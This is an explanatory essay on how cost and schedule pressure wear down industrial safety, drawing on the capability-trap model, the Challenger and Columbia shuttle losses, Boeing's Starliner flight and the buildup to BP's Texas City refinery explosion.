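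The most likely reason is that employers asked for more work per hour to recover the cost. In MIT Sloan's *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries*, injuries from repetitive strain rose about twice as fast as injuries overall. The California Department of Public Health also cites a 2025 study in which poultry plant workers who did more tasks per minute faced a higher risk of such injuries.

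But workers can also choose whether to report strain injuries, since these develop gradually and have no obvious moment of injury. Compensation for lost work generally rises with pay, so a higher minimum wage might have encouraged more people to claim. The study is good evidence that claims rose, but somewhat weaker evidence that the work became more dangerous by the same amount. Employers may also have cut training or protective equipment, but the claims data could not isolate that effect.

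### The capability trap

None of these studies explains why managers don't notice the damage and reverse the cuts. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) proposes an answer, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. It describes a capability trap, in which people meet today's target by neglecting the work that would help them meet later ones.

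In their model, output depends on the hours people spend producing and on capability, the output per hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement. When output is below target, a manager can push people to work more hours (the Work Harder loop), which raises output and closes the gap. She can also invest in better methods and equipment (the Work Smarter loop), which closes the gap too, but only after a delay that can last months to years.

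The Shortcuts loop starts when people cannot work more hours. They skip maintenance to spend more time on production. Output rises at once, and the machines deteriorate only later. Repenning and Sterman call the interval before the damage appears a grace period.

In the Reinvestment loop, declining capability then pushes output below target again, the pressure returns and people skip more maintenance. The loop can also run upwards, because a plant that improves its methods gains time for further improvement, but in most of the organisations studied it ran downwards.

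An invented example shows how the trap can mislead a competent manager. A plant's crew works 100 hours a month, 80 on production and 20 on maintenance, and makes one unit per production hour. Without maintenance, wear would reduce hourly output by 5% a month. Twenty hours of maintenance prevent the decline entirely, and 10 hours halve it to 2.5%.

The manager halves maintenance in month 1. By month 6, output would fall below the original 80 units, so she cuts the remaining maintenance. Suppose the monthly chance of a serious accident starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each month of half maintenance and by 0.2 points after each month without maintenance.

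| | Maintenance hours | Units per production hour | Monthly output | Chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 0.1% |
| Month 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90.0 | 0.1% |
| Month 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 81.3 | 0.5% |
| Month 6 | 0 | 0.88 | 88.1 | 0.6% |
| Month 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 79.5 | 1.0% |

Each maintenance cut raises output immediately, and for seven months the plant produces more than it did before she started cutting. In month 8, output falls below 80 units, and there is no maintenance left to cut. If she changes nothing, by the end of month 12 the plant has produced slightly less in total than if she had left maintenance alone, and its monthly output is down to 65 units.

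She has even less warning of an accident. The risk has risen tenfold by month 8, yet there is a 96% chance that all eight months pass without a serious accident. Output falls within the year, but she may well retire before a serious accident happens. Rasmussen's model explains why work drifts towards the safety boundary, and the delay in the present model helps to explain why the people in charge believe they have found a saving.

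Managers can also draw the wrong conclusion about their staff. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who wants six more productive hours per person each week. Employees gain two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping maintenance, training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and applies more pressure next time.

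Staff often help hide what they have cut. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because they overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else would have to admit a problem first. Companies also promoted people who rescued troubled projects, while those who had prevented trouble had no visible achievement to point to.

The evidence for the trap comes from interviews, company records and simulations, mostly about output and quality. Repenning and Sterman did not estimate how common the trap is or test it against accident rates, so applying it to major accidents is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is reasonable where the same maintenance keeps a plant both productive and safe, as it does for many pumps and valves.

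### When safety and productivity conflict

The Work Smarter loop is also a reason to expect safety and productivity to go together, since a plant with reliable equipment and well-trained staff has fewer stoppages as well as fewer injuries. Repenning and Sterman cite research in which companies seriously committed to Total Quality Management, a method for finding and removing the causes of defects, outperformed their competitors.

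Cohn and Wardlaw found that each standard deviation increase in a firm's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower market value. They estimated that each injury cost the firm roughly $99,000, but advised treating that figure with caution. Bad management could both lower a firm's value and injure its workers, without either causing the other. That possibility also suggests that good managers can make a firm both safer and more valuable.

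Enforcing safety rules doesn't have to hurt a business either. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, followed US plants after surprise OSHA inspections. Plants that received low fines later employed more people and were less likely to close, while high fines had the opposite effects. Jobs and closures are only rough measures of productivity, and plants with high fines may have had more expensive problems to fix.

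These findings are compatible with the mining results because the two mostly concern different time spans. A mine that trains its workers may well produce more over several years, but in a quarter when the gold price is high, an hour of training still takes an hour away from digging. The conflict between safety and production is sharpest when a plant is running at full capacity, when a deadline is close, or when the firm can't borrow to cover the cost of waiting.

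Whether extra money improves safety also depends on the precaution. Stronger hoisting cable costs money but hardly slows anyone down, so extra cash solves the problem. A rule against using a faulty machine until it is repaired reduces production time, and managers at a rich firm with a full order book may resent it as much as those at a poor one.

Safety spending is hardest to reconcile with financial targets when the hazard is rare. A firm that prevents frequent breakdowns gets its money back within a few years, but one that spends heavily to prevent an explosion expected once in 500 years will probably never see a return. The spending may still be right, because the loss would be enormous and would fall partly on neighbours and employees, but it is unlikely to help the manager who approves it meet any target.

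### Common injuries and major accidents

Most of the injuries in these studies are sprains, cuts, bruises and broken bones from falls, heavy lifting and contact with objects. Process safety depends on different precautions, such as inspecting pipes and testing alarms. A refinery that reduces falls with better handrails will improve its injury rate even if it postpones inspecting a corroding pipe. BP's Texas City refinery came to look safer than it was in this way.

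Fatal and non-fatal injury rates can diverge widely, as they do in mining. Charles and colleagues report that in 2016 miners died at work at nearly three times the rate of US private-sector workers as a whole (10 per 100,000 against 3.6), though mining tends to have a lower rate of non-fatal injuries.

Workplace injuries and chemical accidents can also follow different trends. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026), US workplaces had 2.5 million non-fatal injuries in 2024, the fewest since 2003. PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, counts 131 accidental chemical releases in 2025, up from 83 in 2021. The official figures behind that count exist only because PEER and its allies went to court for them, and some of the rise may be due to companies getting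 used to reporting.

A few researchers have looked at serious accidents directly. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies in which airlines with thinner operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents, and another in which deaths in Chinese coal mines rose with the owners' debt. These results agree with the injury studies, but each comes from a single industry where fatal accidents are frequent enough to measure.

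Even a sample as large as Caskey and Ozel's is too small for any statistical method to distinguish a 12% increase in rarer disasters from chance. If one site in 10,000 had a major accident each year, a sample of that size would contain about 3.5 of them, and a 12% increase would add less than half an accident.

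## NASA's two shuttle losses: Challenger and Columbia

The best evidence on disasters this rare comes from single cases with unusually full records, such as NASA's space shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, counted 133 successful missions and two losses. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. Both crews of seven died. Before each loss, NASA had seen the same kind of fault on earlier flights that returned safely.

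### A joint that opened under pressure

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the launch pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings about a quarter inch thick. In each pair, the primary ring had to hold back the hot gas, and the secondary ring was there in case it failed. Putty shielded both from the heat. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the loss of Challenger. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* attributes the loss to a failed seal between the two lower segments of the right booster.

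Thiokol won the contract in 1973 largely on cost, although NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders for design, development and verification. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor. Thiokol had calculated that the pressure would squeeze the joint shut, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the second called Thiokol's position completely unacceptable. The Rogers Commission found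 no reply to either.

In 1980 NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the joint had opened. In December 1982 Marshall dropped the R, so the joint was no longer classified as having a backup. NASA's rules required one, so the joint now needed a waiver. A senior official signed it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two other NASA officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the launch could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

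After the label changed, managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to think of the secondary ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases, and some of their documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

### Five years of O-ring damage

The boosters had field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, and nozzle joints near the base. Both kinds suffered damage. The table lists the main events with NASA's flight codes.

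| Flight | What engineers found | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the top-level review and the anomaly tracking system |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted that some erosion might happen again |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
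| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, and an eroded secondary ring | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it before every flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and soot beyond the primary rings of two field joints | Left it out of the next top-level review |

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode an O-ring by 0.090 inches at most. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA approved further flights on that safety margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later described the margin as wide. He was comparing the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a later test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

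*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) described a repeating cycle in these events. A signal of danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. After 41-B, for example, the signal was a charred ring, which Thiokol acknowledged in a problem report. Engineers then compared 0.090 inches with 0.095, and officials accepted the risk at the top-level review on 30 March 1984. The next shuttle flew a week later and came back with more damage to its seals.

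In each cycle, reviewers compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time, not with the original design. When soot got past the primary rings in January 1985, for example, the top-level review accepted the risk and cited the March 1984 review as support. Engineers have to revise their expectations when a machine surprises them. The normalisation of deviance differs from this ordinary learning because the standard moves without anyone deciding that it should, as happened at NASA.

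The damage in April 1985 should have broken the cycle. Gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, although the calculated maximum was 0.090, or 0.070 in a newer model. Mulloy told the Commission that the maximum applied only if the ring sealed, and this ring never had. Engineers blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings to confirm that they sealed. Putty could hide a bad ring at 100 pounds per square inch (psi), so the engineers raised the pressure to 200 psi for the nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why such a large error in the analysis of the nozzle joint had not made them doubt the analysis of the field joint. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check.

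The stronger check also blew more holes in the putty, which let through jets of hot gas that burned the rings. Damage to nozzle joints rose from 12% of flights at the original 50 psi to 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission that they had known about this side effect. They accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

After the April flight, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. NASA's definition suggested that the problem had to be solved, or that someone had to show it would not recur, before the next flight. Mulloy discussed the constraint at his readiness reviews and waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know the constraint existed.

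By then, some engineers at Thiokol were seriously worried. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October Robert Ebeling, a manager at the company, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, but when the Commission asked if he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

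In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a letter proposing to close the O-ring problem, although the task force was still looking for a solution. When Rogers later asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy later called the entry a mistake.

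### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F. Ebeling gathered Thiokol's engineers on the afternoon before the launch, and that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

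The engineers worried about timing because the joint opened within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the rings had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the metal. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, while a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, the ring had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. Thiokol thought the secondary ring would seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds.

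Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The company had never before advised against a launch. Mulloy rejected the reasoning and objected that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April for warm enough weather. George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

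His challenge had some basis, because the October flight had launched at 75°F and still had soot beyond its primary rings, which made cold look like a poor explanation. According to Aerossurance, Thiokol was also presenting data it had earlier used to support launches. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware himself and that the soot was much worse on the cold flight, but he could not quantify the danger.

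Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching. Boisjoly used photographs of blackened grease and Thompson used a sketch of the joint, and they stopped when they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out their reasons. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

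Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol had in effect given the company stop authority, which its managers then surrendered. Lund later told the Rogers Commission how this had happened:

> "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready"

Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening Lund and his colleagues looked for a way to prove that the motor would fail, and gave in when they could not find one. Lund said he should have noticed that the roles had switched, but did not until days later. He had an obvious motive for shifting blame to NASA, but Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch to the end, described the same reversal. Hardy, by contrast, remembered a full discussion of the kind NASA often held before flights.

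Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, as Lund thought he had to. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of the seals did not fail even on Challenger. Nor could anyone have proved that the joints were safe, because no shuttle had flown at that temperature. The same evidence would therefore have stopped the launch under the usual burden of proof, which required showing that it was safe, but allowed it under the reversed one.

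At the launch site in Florida, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme, about ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he thought the matter belonged to his own level and was settled. Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the Commission, said that if he had just had a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing might fall off, he would at least tell the pilot. Aldrich and three other senior officials testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection.

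### What the temperature data could show

The managers on the call compared only the flights with damaged field joints, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. After the accident, the Commission included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

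That figure slightly overstates the link with cold, because all four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure on the field joints to 200 psi. The higher pressure could have caused part of the damage. The Commission lists 15 flights whose field joints were checked at that pressure. All four cold flights had damage, as did two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce a split like that about once in 90 times, so the link with cold is still strong.

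Edward Tufte, a statistician, thought that a full display of the data would probably have led to a different decision. Aerossurance cautions that nobody may have collected all the data in one place by then. Even a complete chart might not have changed the decision. It would have shown that cold made damage more likely, but Mulloy and his colleagues had been accepting damage for two years. They would also have had to believe that the damage at 31°F, the Commission's figure for the joint at launch, could be of a different kind from any seen after earlier flights.

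### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Managers who thought the shuttle extremely safe had little reason to ground it over a scorched O-ring. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

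According to Jones, a contractor that studied the record of solid-fuel boosters found that about 1 in 40 had failed. The NASA office that had commissioned the study assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead, on the basis of "engineering judgment". Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for these lower rates and thought about 1 in 100 was more realistic.

Jones, a NASA engineer, traces the habit to the Apollo programme. An early calculation predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the moon. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and the agency stopped making them. Apollo then succeeded, partly because its engineers were so afraid of failure, but people at NASA concluded that the calculations had overstated the risk.

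With hindsight, the engineers' estimate of the risk was much closer than the managers'. If the risk per flight had been the managers' 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were too few to show which estimate was right, and they did not support a figure as low as the managers'.

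### Schedule pressure and the belief that it was safe to fly

The Rogers Commission considered pressure an important factor in the Challenger accident. It found that NASA had published a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990 without providing adequate resources, and that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also thought that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems within the center instead of reporting them to their superiors. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's verdict that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

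Vaughan began with a similar suspicion. She was looking for a case of corporate misconduct, and the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She then spent most of a decade studying 122,000 pages of NASA material, the Commission's 160 interviews and interviews of her own. When she closely examined the three most controversial rule violations, she found that people had followed NASA's rules each time. For example, commissioners had thought a waiver meant that a manager had disregarded a requirement, but waivers were a formal NASA procedure.

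She concluded that engineers and managers had sincerely come to believe that flying with eroded rings was safe, because their analyses and the safe returns seemed to confirm it. Besides the normalisation of deviance, her explanation included what she called the culture of production. Schedules and budgets shaped everyday work so thoroughly that people saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal and took risks without being ordered to.

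The rest of her explanation was structural secrecy, her term for the way detail disappears as information moves up an organisation, even if nobody hides anything. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page that did not mention temperature.

Much of the evidence fits her account. Thiokol's engineers had described the erosion as acceptable, and the company itself had proposed closing the problem. Boisjoly testified that bench tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Nobody has proved the popular theory that the White House or NASA headquarters demanded a launch that day.

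Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules does not always hold. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it did not. Marshall also did not give the 1981 erosion a tracking number, although it gave them to other flight anomalies. Nor did everyone believe the joint was safe. Ray had objected to it since 1977, and by the summer of 1985 Boisjoly was describing the decision to keep flying as a mistake. Her explanation therefore fits the years of drift up to early 1985 better than the final months, when some of those closest to the joint no longer thought it safe.

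There is also plenty of evidence of schedule pressure. An August 1985 briefing for NASA headquarters called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint "most critical" and also recommended testing a second kind of putty "to protect the flight program schedule". Mulloy complained about waiting until April. But such remarks do not show whether a manager knew he was risking lives, because one who was sure that the joint would hold might object to a delay in the same words as one who was less sure. The Commission and Vaughan agree that there was pressure and disagree mainly about how far managers recognised the danger they were accepting.

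Feynman thought the shuttle's managers were playing "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight persuaded them to lower their standards a little. Vaughan disagreed, because they had engineering analysis to rely on as well as luck. Feynman was closer to right about the quality of the reasoning, since an analysis with a 5% margin had already failed for one joint. But his comparison implies that those involved knew they were risking disaster, and Vaughan had good evidence that most of them did not think they were.

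Her account can be criticised for excusing the managers, because no one in particular seems responsible if everyone followed procedure and shared a mistaken belief. McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies and O-Rings*, is harsher on some of those involved. It reports unhelpful and untruthful behaviour by people at NASA and Thiokol, which Aerossurance places in the days and months after the disaster. The Commission was disturbed by Mulloy's testimony that everyone up the chain had known about the O-ring concern, when the readiness reviews for Challenger did not mention it.

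However, dishonesty after an accident is weak evidence of what people believed before it, because someone who made an honest mistake also has reason to cover it up. Explaining why people shared a belief also does not excuse every decision they based on it. Mulloy could have thought the launch safe and still told Aldrich that the contractor had first advised against it. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, so a telephone call might have saved the crew whether or not anyone was dishonest.

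NASA could prevent another accident by replacing managers if a few reckless ones had caused the first, but if Vaughan was right, their successors would drift in the same way once they faced the same schedules, budgets and reporting lines. Most of the people were different by the time NASA lost Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

During Columbia's launch in 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage did not affect the shuttle in orbit, but the wing failed in the heat of re-entry.

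Foam had also come off the tank on earlier flights. The shuttles returned with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance matter rather than a danger to the crew. When foam struck part of a booster on a flight a few months before Columbia's, managers did not formally class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and launches continued. NASA was also trying to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the wing asked for images of it, but managers did not pursue the requests.

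This closely resembles what happened with the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose report Jones quotes at length, criticised NASA for "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices", such as testing to find out why a system was not meeting its requirements. It also found that organisational barriers had kept safety information from those who needed it and had stifled differences of professional opinion. The deeper causes it listed included years of tight resources, schedule pressure and the habit of describing the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still a developmental one.

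Engineers testing an experimental vehicle expect to explain unexpected damage before the next flight, whereas people running an operational vehicle as a delivery service repair the same damage and check the schedule.

Columbia strengthens Vaughan's case, since the pattern returned under different managers. But the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. According to Aerossurance, she appeared before the board as an expert witness and then worked for it as a researcher, developing chapters on the organisational causes. Investigators who already know a theory also recognise it more easily in a new case.

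Jones thinks that the investigators of both accidents focused on decisions made too late. In his view, NASA made the fatal decisions when it designed the shuttle without calculating its risks. It put a crew compartment with fragile heat-resistant tiles beside the fuel tank, where foam could hit it, and left out the escape systems of earlier spacecraft. NASA had also promised many cheap flights to win support for the programme, and this promise then created the schedule pressure. He argues that by the time of the final decisions, only luck or extraordinary action could have prevented a loss.

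This explains why the shuttle was so dangerous, and why better meetings could never have made it as safe as managers believed. It explains less well why known faults remained. NASA did redesign the booster joint during the almost three-year pause in flights after Challenger. NASA could have started that work in 1977, when Ray asked for a redesign, or at least stopped flying in the summer of 1985. An unsafe design also gives an organisation more reason to investigate near-misses, because each one is more likely to be a warning.

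### Why the reforms after Challenger did not last

NASA kept some of the changes it made after Challenger. It continued to use the redesigned joint and resumed calculating the probability of an accident. Its estimates settled at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, close to what engineers had told Feynman.

The organisational reforms were much less successful. The Rogers Commission wanted safety oversight to be independent of the shuttle programme. The Columbia investigators found that NASA's response "did not meet the Commission's intent" and that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Part of what looks like decay was therefore NASA's failure to fully carry out a reform. Jones notes that both investigations recommended safety organisations with their own funding and reporting lines, and that these had proved difficult to establish.

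Unlike a new booster joint, which needs no one's support once it is installed, a safety office has to win an argument each time it wants to delay a flight. It loses influence if the managers it is supposed to check control its budget. The Columbia investigators therefore recommended both an independent technical authority and an independent safety organisation, and cited the US Navy's submarine programme as a model.

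Pressure on NASA also returned in the years after Challenger. The Commission had warned that reliance on the shuttle created a "relentless pressure" to fly more often, and it wanted NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* repeats the warning and sets out the agency's response. In 1996, however, Vaughan wrote that the economic strain of the Challenger period had come back. She observed that few of the top administrators who had lived through the accident were still at NASA, and that the new leaders talked about safety while they cut budgets. She published this seven years before the loss of Columbia, so it is free of the hindsight that affects most explanations of disasters.

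Her warning also suggests why memory alone is a weak safeguard. The people who remember an accident eventually leave, while every safe flight gives their successors a reason to think the problem is solved. An organisation can slow this process with rules that stay in force when the staff change, such as a requirement to judge every anomaly against the original design. But Marshall already had a rule that an unsolved problem should hold up a launch, and Mulloy waived it six times. Such a rule works only if someone outside the project has to agree to the waiver.

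### The Starliner crew flight

NASA's findings on a more recent spacecraft, Boeing's Starliner, are a partial check on whether the pattern has gone. Starliner took off on 5 June 2024, carrying astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight to the space station. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) gives the flight's planned length as eight to 14 days. The propulsion system developed faults, the spacecraft lost manoeuvrability as it approached the station, and NASA extended the mission to 93 days. The astronauts did not return until March 2025.

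Nobody was hurt, and NASA did not at first class the Starliner flight as a serious mishap. In February 2026 it published an investigation that had been complete since November, and Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December, declared the flight a Type A mishap, the agency's most severe category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* gives the official grounds as the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage. Isaacman said that NASA should have used the category from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on track (ClickOrlando, 2026).

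The delay in classification closely resembles the shuttle cases. In all three, people at NASA gave a near-miss a milder label than the danger warranted. In Starliner's case, the administrator named pressure as the reason. Starliner had also had problems on its earlier uncrewed flights. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," Isaacman said in a statement quoted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

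According to Scientific American, he told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware, and that if uncorrected it could create a culture incompatible with human spaceflight. He could say so more easily than his predecessors because he had not been in charge during the flight. Boeing replied that the report would reinforce its existing efforts to improve the spacecraft, NASASpaceflight (2026) reported.

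NASA also responded differently to Starliner than to the O-ring erosion of 1981. After the erosion, nobody mentioned the damage in the top-level review before the shuttle flew again. With Starliner, NASA investigated a flight on which nobody had died, published the result and raised the flight's classification, though this took 20 months from launch. Isaacman said that engineers must understand and fix the faults before any more astronauts fly on it. That puts the burden of proof back on those who want to launch, though this may not last when the next deadline approaches.

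## BP's Texas City refinery: how a weak safety culture is measured and missed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) modelled its inquiry on the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, so it examined the company's culture as well as its equipment. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's managers had been receiving warnings about the refinery for years, some from audits and surveys they had ordered themselves.

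That morning, after a maintenance shutdown, operators restarted a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level gauge worked only within the bottom nine feet and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid eventually spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the extra pressure opened the relief valves. The valves emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases, whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Those who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

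### Eight earlier releases from the same stack

The CSB found eight serious incidents involving this drum between 1994 and 2004. Two caused fires, and six produced a cloud of flammable vapour near the ground that could have exploded if ignited. In February 1994, for example, a misleading gauge led operators to overfill another tower in the same unit. Large amounts of vapour came out of the stack, and the crew shut the unit down and sprayed water until the release stopped.

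Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. The CSB's counts vary slightly, but Amoco and BP investigated no more than three of the eight incidents, and only two of them as safety incidents. They reported five as environmental releases, and the other three did not appear in any BP database.

A flare system, which catches the liquid and burns the vapour, disposes of such releases more safely. Amoco's safety standard barred new stacks of the Texas City type and required the company to replace old ones when it made major changes to a unit. Managers had several chances to make that replacement.

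| Year | Opportunity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Amoco's planners proposed eliminating stacks open to the air | No separate funding, because regulators seemed unlikely to require the change |
| 1992–94 | OSHA cited the refinery for unsafe relief valves on another unit | Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement |
| 1993 | A waste project would have replaced all the stacks with flares | Amoco rejected it because it cost $400 million |
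| 1997 | Amoco replaced the drum and stack | It installed similar equipment without a flare |
| 2002 | Contractors asked whether a new flare line should also serve this unit | The refinery manager chose a smaller line, which saved $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | A project to reduce benzene emissions considered connecting the drum to a flare | BP chose another option, then cancelled that too as the project's cost rose from $6 million to $89 million |

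The $150,000 that BP saved by not buying the wider line was tiny compared with the explosion's losses of more than $1.5 billion. If connecting the unit had required no other spending, the line would have been worth buying even if it reduced the chance of such a loss by only one in 10,000. The connection would have cost more than that, and in 2002 nobody knew that this stack would be the one to cause a disaster. But the earlier releases were the best evidence that the risk was much higher than one in 10,000, and most of them were missing from the records that BP's safety staff used.

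### Budget cuts and the cost of breakdowns

Between 1992 and 1999, Amoco cut the refinery's fixed costs by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25%. The manager of one BP refinery thought this unsafe after years of cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target. Its cuts included inspection staff, fire drills and training courses, and its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

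In 2002 the new director of BP's sites in the area thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which found more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years. One of BP's vice-presidents then asked how the refinery had got into such a poor state. BP's analysts blamed the reduction in maintenance spending. They also wrote that people at Texas City tended to accept cuts without challenge and did not speak up when the cuts made operations less safe.

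Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap predicts this pattern. The spending also made an industry comparison misleading. Texas City was spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so its managers set a target of cutting that spending by 25%, although part of the excess resulted from earlier neglect.

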